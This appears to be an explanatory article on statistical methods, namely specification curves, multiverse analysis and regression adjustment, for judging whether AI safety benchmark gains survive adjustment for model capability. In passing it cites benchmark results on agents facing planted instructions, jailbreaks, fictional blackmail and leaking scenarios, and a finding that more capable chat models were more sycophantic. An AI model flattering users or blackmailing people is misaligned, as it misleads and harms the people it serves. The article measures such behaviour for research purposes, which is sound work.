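# Specification curves and multiverse analysis for capability-adjusted AI safety findings

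## What is a capability-adjusted safety finding?

A capability-adjusted safety finding is a claim that language models trained with a certain safety method score higher on a safety test than other models of equal capability. The main difficulty is making the comparison at equal capability, because developers rarely release two models that differ only in their safety training. Researchers usually start with models of unequal capability and estimate how their safety scores would compare if their capability were equal. To do this, they must choose a measure of capability, a set of models, and an assumption about how safety scores change as capability grows. Reasonable people make different choices, and the finding can grow, vanish or change sign as a result. Social scientists face the same problem, and some address it with a specification curve, a plot of the estimates from every defensible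 combination of choices.

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring a model's responses. The cases might be harmful requests, with the share of refusals as the score, or tasks for an agent (a model that acts through software tools) where an attacker has planted instructions in the material the agent reads. Capability benchmarks work the same way but measure knowledge or skill. For example, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. A capability covariate is a capability score that an analyst includes in a safety comparison to compare models at equal capability.

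Safety scores can depend on capability in ways that have little to do with safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four benchmarks for agents. One of them, AgentHarm, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest of the 18 models compared, and it also had the second-lowest GPQA score. It may well refuse many requests, but we cannot tell refusal from incompetence by the score alone. On R-Judge, where models label stored records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe, capability seems to help. Accuracy, averaged over the safe and unsafe records, had a rank correlation of +0.71 with MMLU. (A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same models; +1 means that they agree exactly and 0 that they are unrelated.) Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had already found,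 in *Safetywashing*, that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability.

If the models with the safety method are also more capable, and capability by itself raises the score, then the raw difference between the groups mixes the effect of the method with the effect of capability. This is called confounding, and it happens whenever a third factor influences the outcome and also differs between the groups.

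In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, for example, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested a safety training method that rewards a model for being as helpful as the content policy allows. The older method taught models either to comply or to refuse. The researchers compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The models in the controlled pair differed only in their safety training. The other pair was two products, o3 with the older training and GPT-5 Thinking with the new, which also differ in architecture, data and overall capability, as the researchers point out. In the controlled pair, the new training improved safety on dual-use prompts (requests with both legitimate and harmful uses) and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. The products showed broadly similar patterns.

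From the released products alone, a reader could not tell how much of any gain came from the training method and how much from GPT-5 being the more capable model. Outside evaluators nearly always face this problem, because companies change many things at once between models and nobody outside the company can train a second model that differs only in the training method. Statistical adjustment is a weaker substitute for that controlled comparison.

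### Three different estimands

An estimand is the exact quantity that an analyst wants to estimate. The methods article *What Is Your Estimand?* urges researchers to state it precisely, without reference to any particular regression. For the claim at the top of this section, the estimand might be the average difference in benchmark score, at the same level of capability, between chat models released in a given year that were trained with the method and those trained without it. A specification is one complete set of analytic choices (for example, a particular capability index, a set of models and a straight-line fit) that turns the data into one estimate. Many specifications can target the same estimand. An analyst can also change the estimand by accident while believing that only the specification has changed. This happens easily here because studies of safety and capability report at least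 three quantities that sound alike.

The opening claim is about a group difference, meaning how far apart models with and without a method, or models from different developers, would score at equal capability. Sometimes two models are so close in capability that comparing them hardly requires a regression. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 53.0% of ordinary tasks and MobileAgent 3.5 on 52.8%. At risky moments, counting only the cases where the agent produced a relevant action, Claude chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%. The gap is more than 56 points at nearly the same measured capability, but it concerns only one pair of models, and the comparison doesn't show what caused it.

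To compare developers as groups, Wang and colleagues used a larger panel (the set of models in an analysis) and included the seven developers with at least three models each. After adjusting the safety ranks for capability, they measured the differences between developers with an effect size that ranges from about 0, when developers do not differ, to 1. The effect size was 0.34 on a test of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, and 0.57 on a test with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues do not interpret either number as causal, because each developer contributes few models and the capability measure may miss the skills that agents need.

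The slope of safety on capability is a different quantity. It is the average change in the safety score when capability rises by one unit. It can be measured without anyone having used a special method, and it is of interest because it shows whether models tend to become safer as their general ability improves. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on applying human rights to people's actual lives, the slope is close to flat in two comparisons. Going from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 adds 0.71 to the Capability score and lowers the Harm average, on which higher means safer, by 0.09. Going from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro adds 0.61 to Capability and 0.11 to the Harm average.

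The answer also depends on the safety outcome. In the original panel of Wang and colleagues, capability had a rank correlation of −0.44 with safety in the blackmail scenarios and +0.08 with safety under jailbreaks. These correlations show the direction and tightness of the relation, but not how many points safety changes with capability.

Anyone reporting a slope should also state what varies. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers ten models in ten languages, or 100 combinations of model and language. Across all of them, accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU correlated at −0.47 with the success rate of attacks, so more able combinations looked safer. After the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. The first number mixes differences between models, differences between languages and anything else that varies with either. The second measures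 only whether attacks on a model succeed less often in the languages where that model is unusually able. Both computations are correct, but a report that gave only one of them as "the relation between capability and safety" would leave readers unsure which of the two had been measured.

The remaining quantity is one model's distance from the score expected at its capability. The analyst fits a line through a panel of models and measures how far above or below it a given model falls. *PropensityBench* (2025) plots its PropensityScore, on which higher means less safe, against ratings from LMArena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The relation across the panel is weak, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, near the top by rating, has one of the highest PropensityScores, while Claude 4 Sonnet has a much lower one than most of the models rated above it. Readers can therefore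 infer little about any single model from a nearly flat slope, and developers may still differ widely. When the slope is zero, adjustment leaves every raw difference between groups unchanged.

Subtracting the capability score from the safety score is a shortcut worth avoiding when measuring distance from a line. *HEARSAYBENCH* reports that GPT-6.1-sol has the widest gap of any model between Capability and Harm average, at 1.09. That gap is fine as a description, but using it to adjust for capability would assume that safety should rise one point for each point of capability, and the family comparisons in the same study come nowhere near that rate.

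### Regression adjustment

To estimate a group difference at equal capability, the standard tool is a regression with two ingredients: which group a model belongs to, and its capability. Statisticians know the two-group version as the analysis of covariance. Schwarz (2025), in *The Ancova model for comparing two groups*, gives the reasoning behind it. If the method had no effect of its own, the groups should still differ in safety, by an amount proportional to their difference in capability. The adjusted difference is whatever the observed gap has beyond that amount:

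adjusted difference = (difference in mean safety) − (pooled within-group slope) × (difference in mean capability)

The slope uses each model's deviations from its own group's mean capability and mean safety, so the gap between the groups cannot affect it. It equals the sum, over all models, of the product of the two deviations, divided by the sum of the squared capability deviations.

Schwarz gives an example with ten fictitious participants, five in each group. The outcome means are 46 and 35, the covariate means are 31 and 32, and the slope is 0.483, so the adjusted difference is 11 − 0.483 × (−1) = 11.48. The adjustment barely changes the estimate because the groups have similar covariate means, but it reduces noise, lowering the p-value from 0.109 to 0.011. In comparisons of AI models, the groups often differ widely in capability, and then the main effect of the adjustment is to change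 the estimate.

The formula assumes that both groups have the same slope, so the gap between them is the same at every level of capability. If the method helped strong models but not weak ones, a single adjusted difference would not describe its effect.

Adjusting for capability does not make the result causal. One of Schwarz's examples compares the high-jump results of male and female school graduates of the same height. A remaining difference might reflect better training opportunities for the boys, which height does not capture. Only random assignment would justify a causal conclusion, and developers do not assign safety methods at random. A company that adopts a new method may also have cleaner training data or longer testing before release, and the adjusted difference would include the effects of these as well as the method's.

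Some studies have no groups. They relate two scores to each other, say a safety benchmark and a separate test of misuse, and want to know whether the relation survives once capability is out of the way. For this they can use a partial rank correlation, the correlation between two rankings after removing from both the part that a third ranking predicts. Wang and colleagues computed theirs in the following steps:

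1. Replace all three variables (the two scores and capability) by the models' ranks, with tied models sharing the average of their places.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts the first score's rank from the capability rank, and keep the residuals, meaning each model's actual rank minus its predicted rank.
3. Do the same for the second score.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two sets of residuals.

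A positive partial rank correlation means that models that rank higher on one test than their capability predicts tend to do so on the other as well. Because the correlation uses only ranks, stretching or compressing a benchmark's scale doesn't change it. But ranks discard the units, so the correlation doesn't measure how many points a method adds.

Both techniques adjust only for the covariate included in the analysis. Wang and colleagues measure capability by combining MMLU and GPQA, which test static knowledge. They warn that this measure does not cover tool use or planning, and that every adjusted result in their study is conditional on it alone.

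### Six invented models

An invented example shows how much can depend on the covariate. Three untreated models have safety scores of 50, 54 and 58, and three models treated with a safety training method have scores of 62, 66 and 70. The mean scores are 54 and 66, so the raw difference is 12 points in favour of the method.

The untreated models score 10, 20 and 30 on all three available capability indexes. The treated models score 30, 40 and 50 on index A; 15, 25 and 35 on index B; and 45, 55 and 65 on index C. Within each group, ten more points of capability goes with four more points of safety on every index, so the pooled within-group slope is always 0.4.

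With index A, the groups differ by 20 points of capability, and the adjusted difference is 12 − 0.4 × 20 = +4. The two models with a capability of 30 show the same difference, since the untreated one scores 58 on safety and the treated one 62. With index B, the capability gap is only 5 points, and the adjusted difference is 12 − 2 = +10. With index C, the gap is 35 points, and the adjusted difference is 12 − 14 = −2, so the method looks slightly harmful. But under index C, no treated model has an untreated counterpart at its own capability level. The −2 comes from extending the untreated line from 30, the capability of its last model, to 45, where the predicted safety score is 64 and the weakest treated model scored 62.

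An analyst who doubts that the indexes space the models correctly might replace each capability score with its rank among the six models, leave safety in points, and run the same regression. Under index A, where two models tie, the untreated models get ranks 1, 2 and 3.5 and the treated ones get 3.5, 5 and 6. The slope becomes about 3.16 points of safety per rank, the groups are 2.67 ranks apart, and the adjusted difference is +3.6. Index B still gives +10, and index C gives exactly 0.

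| Invented index | Capability of treated models | Difference in mean capability | Adjusted difference, capability as scored | Adjusted difference, capability as rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 40, 50 | 20 | +4 | +3.6 |
| B | 15, 25, 35 | 5 | +10 | +10 |
| C | 45, 55, 65 | 35 | −2 | 0 |

The six estimates range from −2 to +10, with a median of 3.8, and all use the same safety scores.

The partial rank correlation between treatment and safety, calculated by the steps above, is about 0.85 with index A and 1.00 with index B. It is undefined with index C, because the capability ranking is identical to the safety ranking and leaves no residuals to correlate. The correlation of 1.00 accompanies a 10-point difference here, but it could also accompany a difference of half a point, so the correlations and point differences do not belong in the same table.

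Predictive accuracy within the groups cannot determine which index to keep, because every index, taken as scored, predicts safety perfectly, with each model on its group's line. The usual standard error depends on the scatter around those lines, which is zero here, so three separate regressions would give estimates of +4, +10 and −2, each with a margin of error of zero. Real data would have scatter, but the standard error would still measure only the uncertainty within one specification, not the disagreement between the indexes.

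Across all six models, ignoring the groups, the correlation with safety is 0.98 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.998 for C. C has the highest correlation because it places all the treated models well above all the untreated ones, so an analyst who chose C for that reason would be adjusting away the difference they set out to measure. In this example, the higher an index's correlation with safety, the worse it makes the method look. Choosing between A, B and C requires an argument about what the indexes measure, because the eighteen capability scores and six safety scores are not enough to decide.

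## How do multiverse analysis and specification curves work?

A reader who sees one estimate usually cannot tell how many others the analyst could have reported. An analyst with the six invented models above could publish +10 or −2, briefly name the capability index used and leave out the alternatives. Every number in the report would still be correct. Social scientists call this freedom to choose among analyses "researcher degrees of freedom". Multiverse analysis and specification curves address it by reporting the estimates from all the defensible analyses together.

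The number of defensible analyses grows quickly because the options multiply. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, gives the example of a study with three ways to measure a variable, two ways to process the data, three kinds of regression and two methods of estimation. If every option is compatible with every other, there are 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 ways to answer one question from one data set, and a conventional paper reports only one of them.

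Choosing among the 36 analyses after seeing the results makes p-values misleading. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A single test where no effect exists has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 20 unrelated tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Analyses of the same data are related, so the chance would be lower, but usually still well above 5%. Even if the analyst runs only one test, its p-value is too low if different data would have led them to choose a different analysis.

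Honest analysts also disagree. In several disciplines, independent teams given the same data and question have chosen different analyses and got different answers. Sometimes a single choice can change the result. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that found 37 dictionaries (lists of positive and negative words) for measuring the tone of news articles. Switching dictionaries could change the size of a finding and even its direction.

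### From extreme bounds to the specification curve

Economists first worked on the choice of covariates. In 1983 Edward Leamer proposed extreme bounds analysis, in which the analyst runs a regression for every possible combination of covariates and calls a relation robust only if it is significant in all of them. Xavier Sala-i-Martin relaxed the criterion in 1997, in an article titled "I just ran two million regressions". He took a weighted average of the test results, so one contrary regression no longer disqualified a finding.

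Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, consider this work the closest to their own but object that it varies only the covariates. Adding or dropping a covariate often changes the quantity being estimated, whereas changing the rule for excluding outliers does so less often. In capability adjustment, for example, dropping the capability covariate turns an adjusted difference into a raw one, which is a different estimand.

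Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis in 2016, starting with data processing. Before running a regression, researchers exclude some records, sort answers into categories and transform variables. Each combination of these choices produces a slightly different data set from the same raw data. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run the analysis on all the data sets that reasonable choices could have produced. Steegen and colleagues applied the method to the effect of fertility on women's religious and political attitudes.

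Simonsohn and colleagues introduced the specification curve in a 2015 working paper and published it in a journal in 2020. They varied the regression itself and the way a hypothesis becomes a testable prediction, as well as data processing. Multiverse analyses traditionally showed p-values, in a histogram or in a grid with one cell for each combination of choices. A specification curve shows the estimates in order of size, so readers can see how large the effect is as well as whether it passes a threshold. Simonsohn and colleagues also added a formal test of the whole set of estimates, whereas the early multiverse analyses mainly described the spread.

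The two terms have since become closer in meaning. Short and colleagues use "multiverse analysis" for the whole family of methods and treat the specification curve as one way to display the results, with more emphasis on inference.

### Listing the specifications

Specification curve analysis has three steps: list the specifications, estimate and plot them, and test them jointly. Each specification must be consistent with the theory under test, expected by the analyst to be statistically valid, and distinct from the others on the list. Simonsohn and colleagues illustrate duplication with log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1), two ways of taking logarithms when some values are zero. Either may be reasonable, but including both would count nearly the same analysis twice.

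To build the list of specifications, the analyst writes down every decision between the hypothesis and the final number, the reasonable options for each decision, and then all the combinations of those options. The analyst removes redundant combinations and any they consider invalid, even if many other people have used them. Researchers who disagree about validity will therefore draw different curves from the same data. If the list is too long to compute, a random sample of a few thousand specifications is enough.

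The main example used by Simonsohn and colleagues is a 2014 study by Kiju Jung and colleagues, which reported that hurricanes with more feminine names cause more deaths. Jung and colleagues argued that people find such storms less threatening and take fewer precautions. Simonsohn and colleagues chose the study because the journal then printed four critiques that objected to its analysis on different grounds. They identified five decisions in the analysis. The options below follow the supplement to the 2020 version of *Specification curve analysis*, by Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson.

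| Decision | Original analysis | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Which storms to include | Leave out the two deadliest, Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416) | Leave out none; leave out only Katrina; leave out both and also the one, two or three remaining storms with the greatest damages |
| How to measure femininity | Ratings from 1 to 11 | Male or female |
| Which regression to run | Negative binomial, a regression designed for counts | Ordinary linear regression on the logarithm of deaths plus one |
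| How the name should matter | More in storms with greater dollar damages and lower air pressure | Damages on a logarithmic scale; wind speed, hurricane category or a combined severity score in place of pressure; damages alone; the same effect at any severity |
| Which covariates to add | None | Year, or a marker for storms after 1979, each combined with damages |

The fourth decision, how to model the name's effect, shows the kind of argument an option needs. Jung and colleagues predicted that feminine names would lead to more deaths in general, but they tested whether the name's effect grows with a storm's damages. That test is defensible because failing to prepare for a harmless storm kills no one. But 90% of the hurricanes killed at least one person, so Simonsohn and colleagues considered a test for an overall difference equally reasonable and included both.

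Simonsohn and colleagues also rejected a regression that treats storms without deaths as a separate class, partly because only 10% of the storms caused no deaths. They kept to the original list of Atlantic hurricanes and left out tropical storms, which also have names and kill people, and which would have more than doubled the sample. Deciding which analyses to leave out therefore takes judgement, as does deciding which to include, and they concede that no curve will ever contain every valid analysis.

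Both versions report a total of 1,728 specifications. The options listed in the supplement multiply to 864, half that number, so the list presumably omits a choice between two options. The discrepancy does not affect the method, but it shows why a report should print the full list of specifications along with the total.

### Estimating and plotting them

Estimates must be in the same unit to be plotted together. In the hurricane study, some specifications rated names from 1 to 11 and others only marked them as male or female, so their coefficients are not comparable. Regressions on the logarithm of deaths produce coefficients in yet another unit. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore converted every result into additional deaths. For specifications that used the ratings, they calculated the difference in predicted deaths between the average rating of the male names and the average rating of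 the female names.

The plot has two halves that share a horizontal axis. Each dot in the upper half shows the estimate from one specification, and its height is the size of the effect. The dots are sorted from the smallest estimate on the left to the largest on the right. The analytic choices hardly matter if the curve is nearly flat, but if it is steep or crosses zero, the size or direction of the finding depends on them. Plots often use colour to mark the significant estimates.

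The lower half is a grid with one row for each option, such as "include all storms" or "negative binomial regression". The column of marks directly below each dot shows which options produced that estimate, so a reader can look up every choice behind the largest one, for instance. If the marks along a row spread evenly from left to right, that option has little effect on the ranking of the estimates. If they cluster at the right, the option tends to go with larger estimates. A single row can mislead when an option matters only in combination with another, so it helps to check a few whole columns at each end.

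In the 2015 working paper, the hurricane estimates range from one fewer death to 12 additional deaths, with a median of 1.63 additional deaths. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 have the sign that Jung and colleagues predicted, but only 37 (about 2%) are statistically significant.

The grid helps explain the 24 estimates with the opposite sign. They require a fairly unusual combination of options, including no control for year, a logarithmic scale for damages and an ordinary linear regression. Someone who wanted to claim that masculine names are deadlier could have reported any of these estimates and defended each choice separately, but the full curve would have shown that the estimate was atypical.

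An option can also make both very low and very high estimates more common. In the 2020 supplement, Simonsohn and colleagues replace the rows of marks with a moving average that shows what share of the specifications near each point on the curve use a given option. About half of the specifications with the lowest estimates have no control for year, compared with about a fifth of those near the median, and the share rises again among the highest estimates. A comparison of average estimates with and without the control could miss this pattern.

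There are too many specifications for the main plot to show them all, so it shows the 50 lowest estimates, the 50 highest and a random 200 of the rest. The extremes make up a third of the dots but only about 6% of the specifications. With such a plot, it is safer to take shares and medians from the text than to judge them by eye.

Critics of the hurricane study had argued over real questions of validity: whether to exclude the deadliest storms, whether to let the effect of damages vary with a storm's intensity, and whether to include damages at all. Simonsohn and colleagues found that even with the original storms and the original treatment of damages, almost any change to another arbitrary choice made the result nonsignificant. The curve therefore let readers see that the finding was fragile without first deciding who was right about damages.

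### Testing the whole curve

The plot alone cannot show whether the estimates are surprising. Nearly 99% of the hurricane estimates have the predicted sign, which seems to be strong support for an effect, but only 2% are significant, which seems to be no support at all. Interpreting either percentage requires knowing what the curve would look like if names had no effect on deaths.

The specifications all reuse the same storms, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Suppose that names are irrelevant but that, by chance, several of the deadliest storms have feminine names. An analysis with ratings will then tend to show more deaths for feminine names, and so will an analysis with a male-or-female marker, with or without the year. Most of the 1,728 estimates will be positive. If several of the deadliest storms had masculine names instead, most would be negative. If all the specifications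 were the same regression, every data set would give 100% agreement on the sign. We should therefore expect a lopsided curve even when there is no effect, and the number of specifications that agree on the sign is poor evidence of one.

Simonsohn and colleagues handle this by building data sets in which the effect is absent and drawing a curve for each of them. For the hurricanes, the procedure is as follows:

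1. Shuffle the column of names, so that each storm receives the name of a randomly chosen storm and keeps its own deaths, damages, year and other characteristics.
2. Estimate all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data.
3. Summarise the resulting curve in a single number, such as the median estimate.
4. Repeat many times (500 in the working paper).
5. Calculate the share of shuffled data sets with a summary at least as extreme as the real one. This share is the p-value of the joint test.

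Any link between name and deaths in a shuffled data set is a coincidence, but shuffling preserves the relations among all the other variables and the overlap between the specifications. The shuffled curves therefore show how much agreement to expect from that overlap alone.

The working paper uses three summaries. The first is the median estimate, which measures the typical effect size. The second is the share of estimates with the dominant sign, which is the sign most estimates in a data set have. This share measures agreement on direction. The third is the share of estimates that are significant and have the dominant sign. The dominant sign can be positive or negative, so a shuffled curve that is 98% negative is as extreme as one that is 98% positive.

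None of the three gives much support to the hurricane finding. About 46% of the shuffled data sets had a median at least as far from zero as the real 1.63 deaths (p = 0.459). The near-unanimity in the sign of the estimates was not very unusual either (p = 0.156). In 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets, there were at least as many significant estimates as the 37 in the real data (p = 0.85). The real data therefore look much like data in which names have no effect, though a small effect could easily go undetected in a sample of fewer than a hundred storms.

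The published version uses a slightly different set of summaries. HBS RCS's *Specification Curve Analysis*, a guide with an example in the statistics program Stata, lists the median estimate and the share of estimates that are significant in the predicted direction. In their 2020 supplement, Simonsohn and colleagues add Stouffer's method, which combines the p-values of all the specifications. It converts each p-value into a z-score (a distance from zero in standard errors) and combines the scores:

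combined z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

Here k is the number of specifications. Because the specifications overlap, statisticians do not know in advance how this total varies when there is no effect, as they would for independent tests. The analyst therefore compares the real total with the totals from the resampled data sets. A specification that just misses significance still adds to the total, but in a count of significant results it would be no different from one with an estimate of zero.

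Resampling can also limit false alarms when the data violate a regression's assumptions, as the supplement shows with a simulation. Simonsohn and colleagues generated counts that violate the assumptions of Poisson regression, a common method for count data, and related them to each of five stand-ins for a variable that had no effect. The ordinary Poisson tests gave a false alarm more than 40% of the time, instead of the correct 5%. The joint tests of all five specifications stayed at 5% or just above. When the variable had a real effect, the joint tests also detected it more often than the individual specifications did, and Stouffer's method detected it most often.

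Shuffling assumes that any storm could have received any name, which is not quite true of the hurricane data. The supplement notes that before 1979 all the hurricanes had names of one sex, so a shuffle across all years can give an early storm a name of the other sex, which it could not have had. Shuffling the earlier and later years separately would be stricter. For data without random assignment, the working paper recommends bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples with replacement from the existing records, in a way that makes the null hypothesis true.

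A significant joint test shows only that chance would rarely produce such a curve. A confounder that every specification leaves out could also produce one. Comparing AI models is also difficult because there are few models and many are closely related.

### The job-application study

A 2004 field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan gives a very different picture. They sent fictitious résumés to real employers and assigned names at random, some distinctively Black (such as Lakisha or Jamal) and some not (such as Emily or Greg). They concluded that applicants with Black names received fewer callbacks and also gained less from a better résumé.

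Simonsohn and colleagues tested both conclusions with the same 90 specifications, which combine two kinds of regression, three samples (everyone, only men, only women) and 15 definitions of a good résumé. There are so many definitions because the experimenters improved résumés in different ways for different jobs, for example by adding a foreign language or removing a gap in employment. One definition is whether the experimenters had assigned the résumé to the high-quality group. Two others use the number of improvements. The remaining 12 use the chance of a callback predicted from the résumé's features, and differ in how they make and use the prediction.

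The working paper gives these results for the two conclusions and for the hurricanes:

| Finding | Median estimate | Estimates with the predicted sign | Significant estimates with the predicted sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names cause more deaths | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) |
| Black names receive fewer callbacks | 3.1 percentage points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
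| Black names gain less from a better résumé | 2.0 percentage points less (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

The shuffled data support the callback finding, since none of the 500 shuffled data sets matched the real median or the real number of significant estimates. The finding would still fail Leamer's rule if the rule were applied to all 90 specifications, because five of them are not significant. Under a rule that requires significance in every specification, one noisy but defensible analysis is enough to reject a finding, and some of these analyses have less data because they use only the men or only the women.

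The weakest evidence in that row is that all 90 estimates have the same sign. Simonsohn and colleagues count ties as half when they calculate p-values, and no shuffled data set can exceed 90 out of 90. The p-value of 0.125 therefore implies that about a quarter of the shuffled data sets also had all 90 estimates on the same side of zero. That fraction is useful to remember when reading that a result "held in every specification". It is especially relevant here because the specifications differ mainly in how they define a good résumé, which was unlikely to change the effect of a randomly assigned name very much.

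The finding about résumé quality is weaker. Most of the estimates are in the predicted direction, but only 13 of the 90 are significant, and of the three joint tests, only the one based on the median passes. Reporting that test alone after running all three would be selecting results again, this time among tests instead of specifications. Analysts can avoid this by choosing the test in advance or reporting all three.

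The curve also makes a gap in the original article hard to overlook. According to the 2020 supplement, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that a better résumé significantly helped applicants without Black names but did not significantly help applicants with them. Showing that the effect differed between the groups requires testing the difference itself, and that difference is not significant in the original article's specifications.

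### Current practice

Short and colleagues divide a multiverse analysis into five steps: decide what to examine, define the set of analyses, compute them, display them and interpret them. The first step includes choosing which result to track, such as an effect size, and deciding the purpose of the analysis. A researcher may want to know how much the results vary, which decisions make them vary, or whether the effect exists. These aims need different designs, so they recommend choosing one aim before listing any options.

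To find the options, researchers can review the literature systematically, consult a panel of experts or ask independent analysts for the one analysis each would prefer. Short and colleagues then recommend judging whole combinations, because options that are fine separately can fail together. For example, a strict rule for removing outliers may be reasonable in general but can make the results unstable when the sample is small and the regression is complex. They also recommend that researchers record every combination they reject, with the reason, and pre-register the procedure, the resulting set and the plan for interpreting it.

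Short and colleagues consider the specification curve a particularly comprehensive display, but with two weaknesses. It becomes crowded when it shows thousands of analyses, and it has no natural way to show that two analyses applied the same operations in a different order. Researchers have developed newer plots and interactive tools to address these problems. Short and colleagues hold researchers responsible for explaining what any display they use means, instead of leaving readers to work it out.

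Most published multiverse analyses still have no joint test. The most common approach is to describe the results with a median effect and the percentage of analyses that are significant in each direction. That practice looks risky after the hurricane and job-application studies, because these percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what the same set of analyses would produce if there were no effect.

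In a recent example of the descriptive approach working well, Linde and colleagues re-examined a study that had found that news outlets write more about China when their country trades more with it. The original estimate was 0.25, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the assumptions) from 0.15 to 0.34. They varied six decisions, including the list of search words, the minimum number of articles per outlet and the type of regression, which gave 144 combinations. All 144 estimates were positive, and most, but not all, of the intervals excluded zero, so the direction of the finding is more secure than its strength.

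Because every added option multiplies the computing time, they advise researchers using computationally intensive methods to pre-register a smaller set of the most important combinations. They also recommend reporting the combinations that fail to run. Complex regressions sometimes fail to converge, and researchers often switch to other settings without mentioning it, which leaves the failed analyses out of the record.

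## Which measures of capability could one adjust for?

An analyst who wants to compare models at equal capability can choose among at least eight kinds of capability covariate. These measures rank the models differently, and most have no value for some models. Many safety researchers now routinely check their benchmarks against capability, a practice that goes back largely to Ren and colleagues, whose capability score is one of the eight.

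### The safetywashing study

Ren and colleagues wanted to find out which safety benchmarks improve simply because models become more capable. Safetywashing is their word for presenting such gains as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect capability scores in a matrix with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They used 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense). Rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates because of its units.
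2. Find the first principal component of the matrix. This is a set of weights, one per benchmark, with squares that add up to 1. The weights are the ones that make the models' weighted totals differ from each other as much as possible. A model's weighted total is its capability score.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on a safety benchmark, reversed where necessary so that higher means safer.

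Benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together produce large differences between models' totals, so the component reflects what the 12 benchmarks have in common. It captured 70.8% of the variance in scores for 26 chat models and 78.3% for 27 base models, which have not yet been trained for conversation.

The paper also tested MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that developers often use to measure alignment with human preferences. Its correlation with the capability score was 0.787 for chat models and 0.642 for base models. In the chat models, the capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.675 on average, but comparing MT-Bench's 0.787 with that average is slightly unfair, because a composite score contains less noise than a single test. The capability score captures 70.8% of the variance in the capability benchmarks, so its correlation with a typical one is about 0.84. By that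 standard, MT-Bench is close to a capability test but not quite one.

Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, had an 82.2% correlation with capability. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak had correlations between −28% and −43%. Resistance to sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) had a correlation of −66.8%, so the more capable chat models were more sycophantic. About half of the benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which ones by argument alone, and recommended that every new safety benchmark report its capability correlation.

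The 2024 study's models and benchmarks are now old. Its chat models include Llama-2 7B and Falcon 40B, and none is more recent than 2024. Some of the results have held up in newer panels. One example is WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge and gives a higher safety score to models that lack it. Its correlation with capability was between −0.81 and −0.88 in the 2024 study. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, reports a correlation of −0.89 between WMDP and general reasoning across 100 open-weight models. Other correlations depend heavily on the panel. When Wang and colleagues enlarged theirs from 21 models to 40, the correlation between capability and safety in their blackmail scenarios shrank from −0.45 to −0.16.

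### From a single test to a composite index

The simplest covariate is the score on one knowledge test, such as MMLU or GPQA. Evaluators can run such a test on almost any model, and developers often publish the results. But when the strongest models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores are nearly equal even if their abilities differ. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, plots the expected score on many benchmarks against general capability. Benchmarks with shallow curves separate models over a wider range of capability than those with steep curves, where scores soon reach the ceiling.

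The choice of test matters even when scores are not near the maximum. Capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5%, so two models can easily swap ranks when the analyst replaces one test with another.

A principal component reduces the influence of any single benchmark. However, it needs a score for every model on every benchmark, so the analyst must either drop models or fill in the missing scores. The means, variances and weights also come from the models included, so adding new models changes the capability scores of the old ones.

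Item response theory, a method from educational testing, tries to separate the ability of the test-taker from the difficulty of the questions. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises around that difficulty. If b = 1 and a = 2, a model of ability 1 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, a model of ability 2 has 88%, and a model of ability 0 has 12%. Fitting the formula to all the answers estimates all three quantities, so models can be compared on one scale even if they answered different questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses these estimates to select questions that suit each model's level, since a question that is informative about a strong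 model may be too hard to be informative about a weak one.

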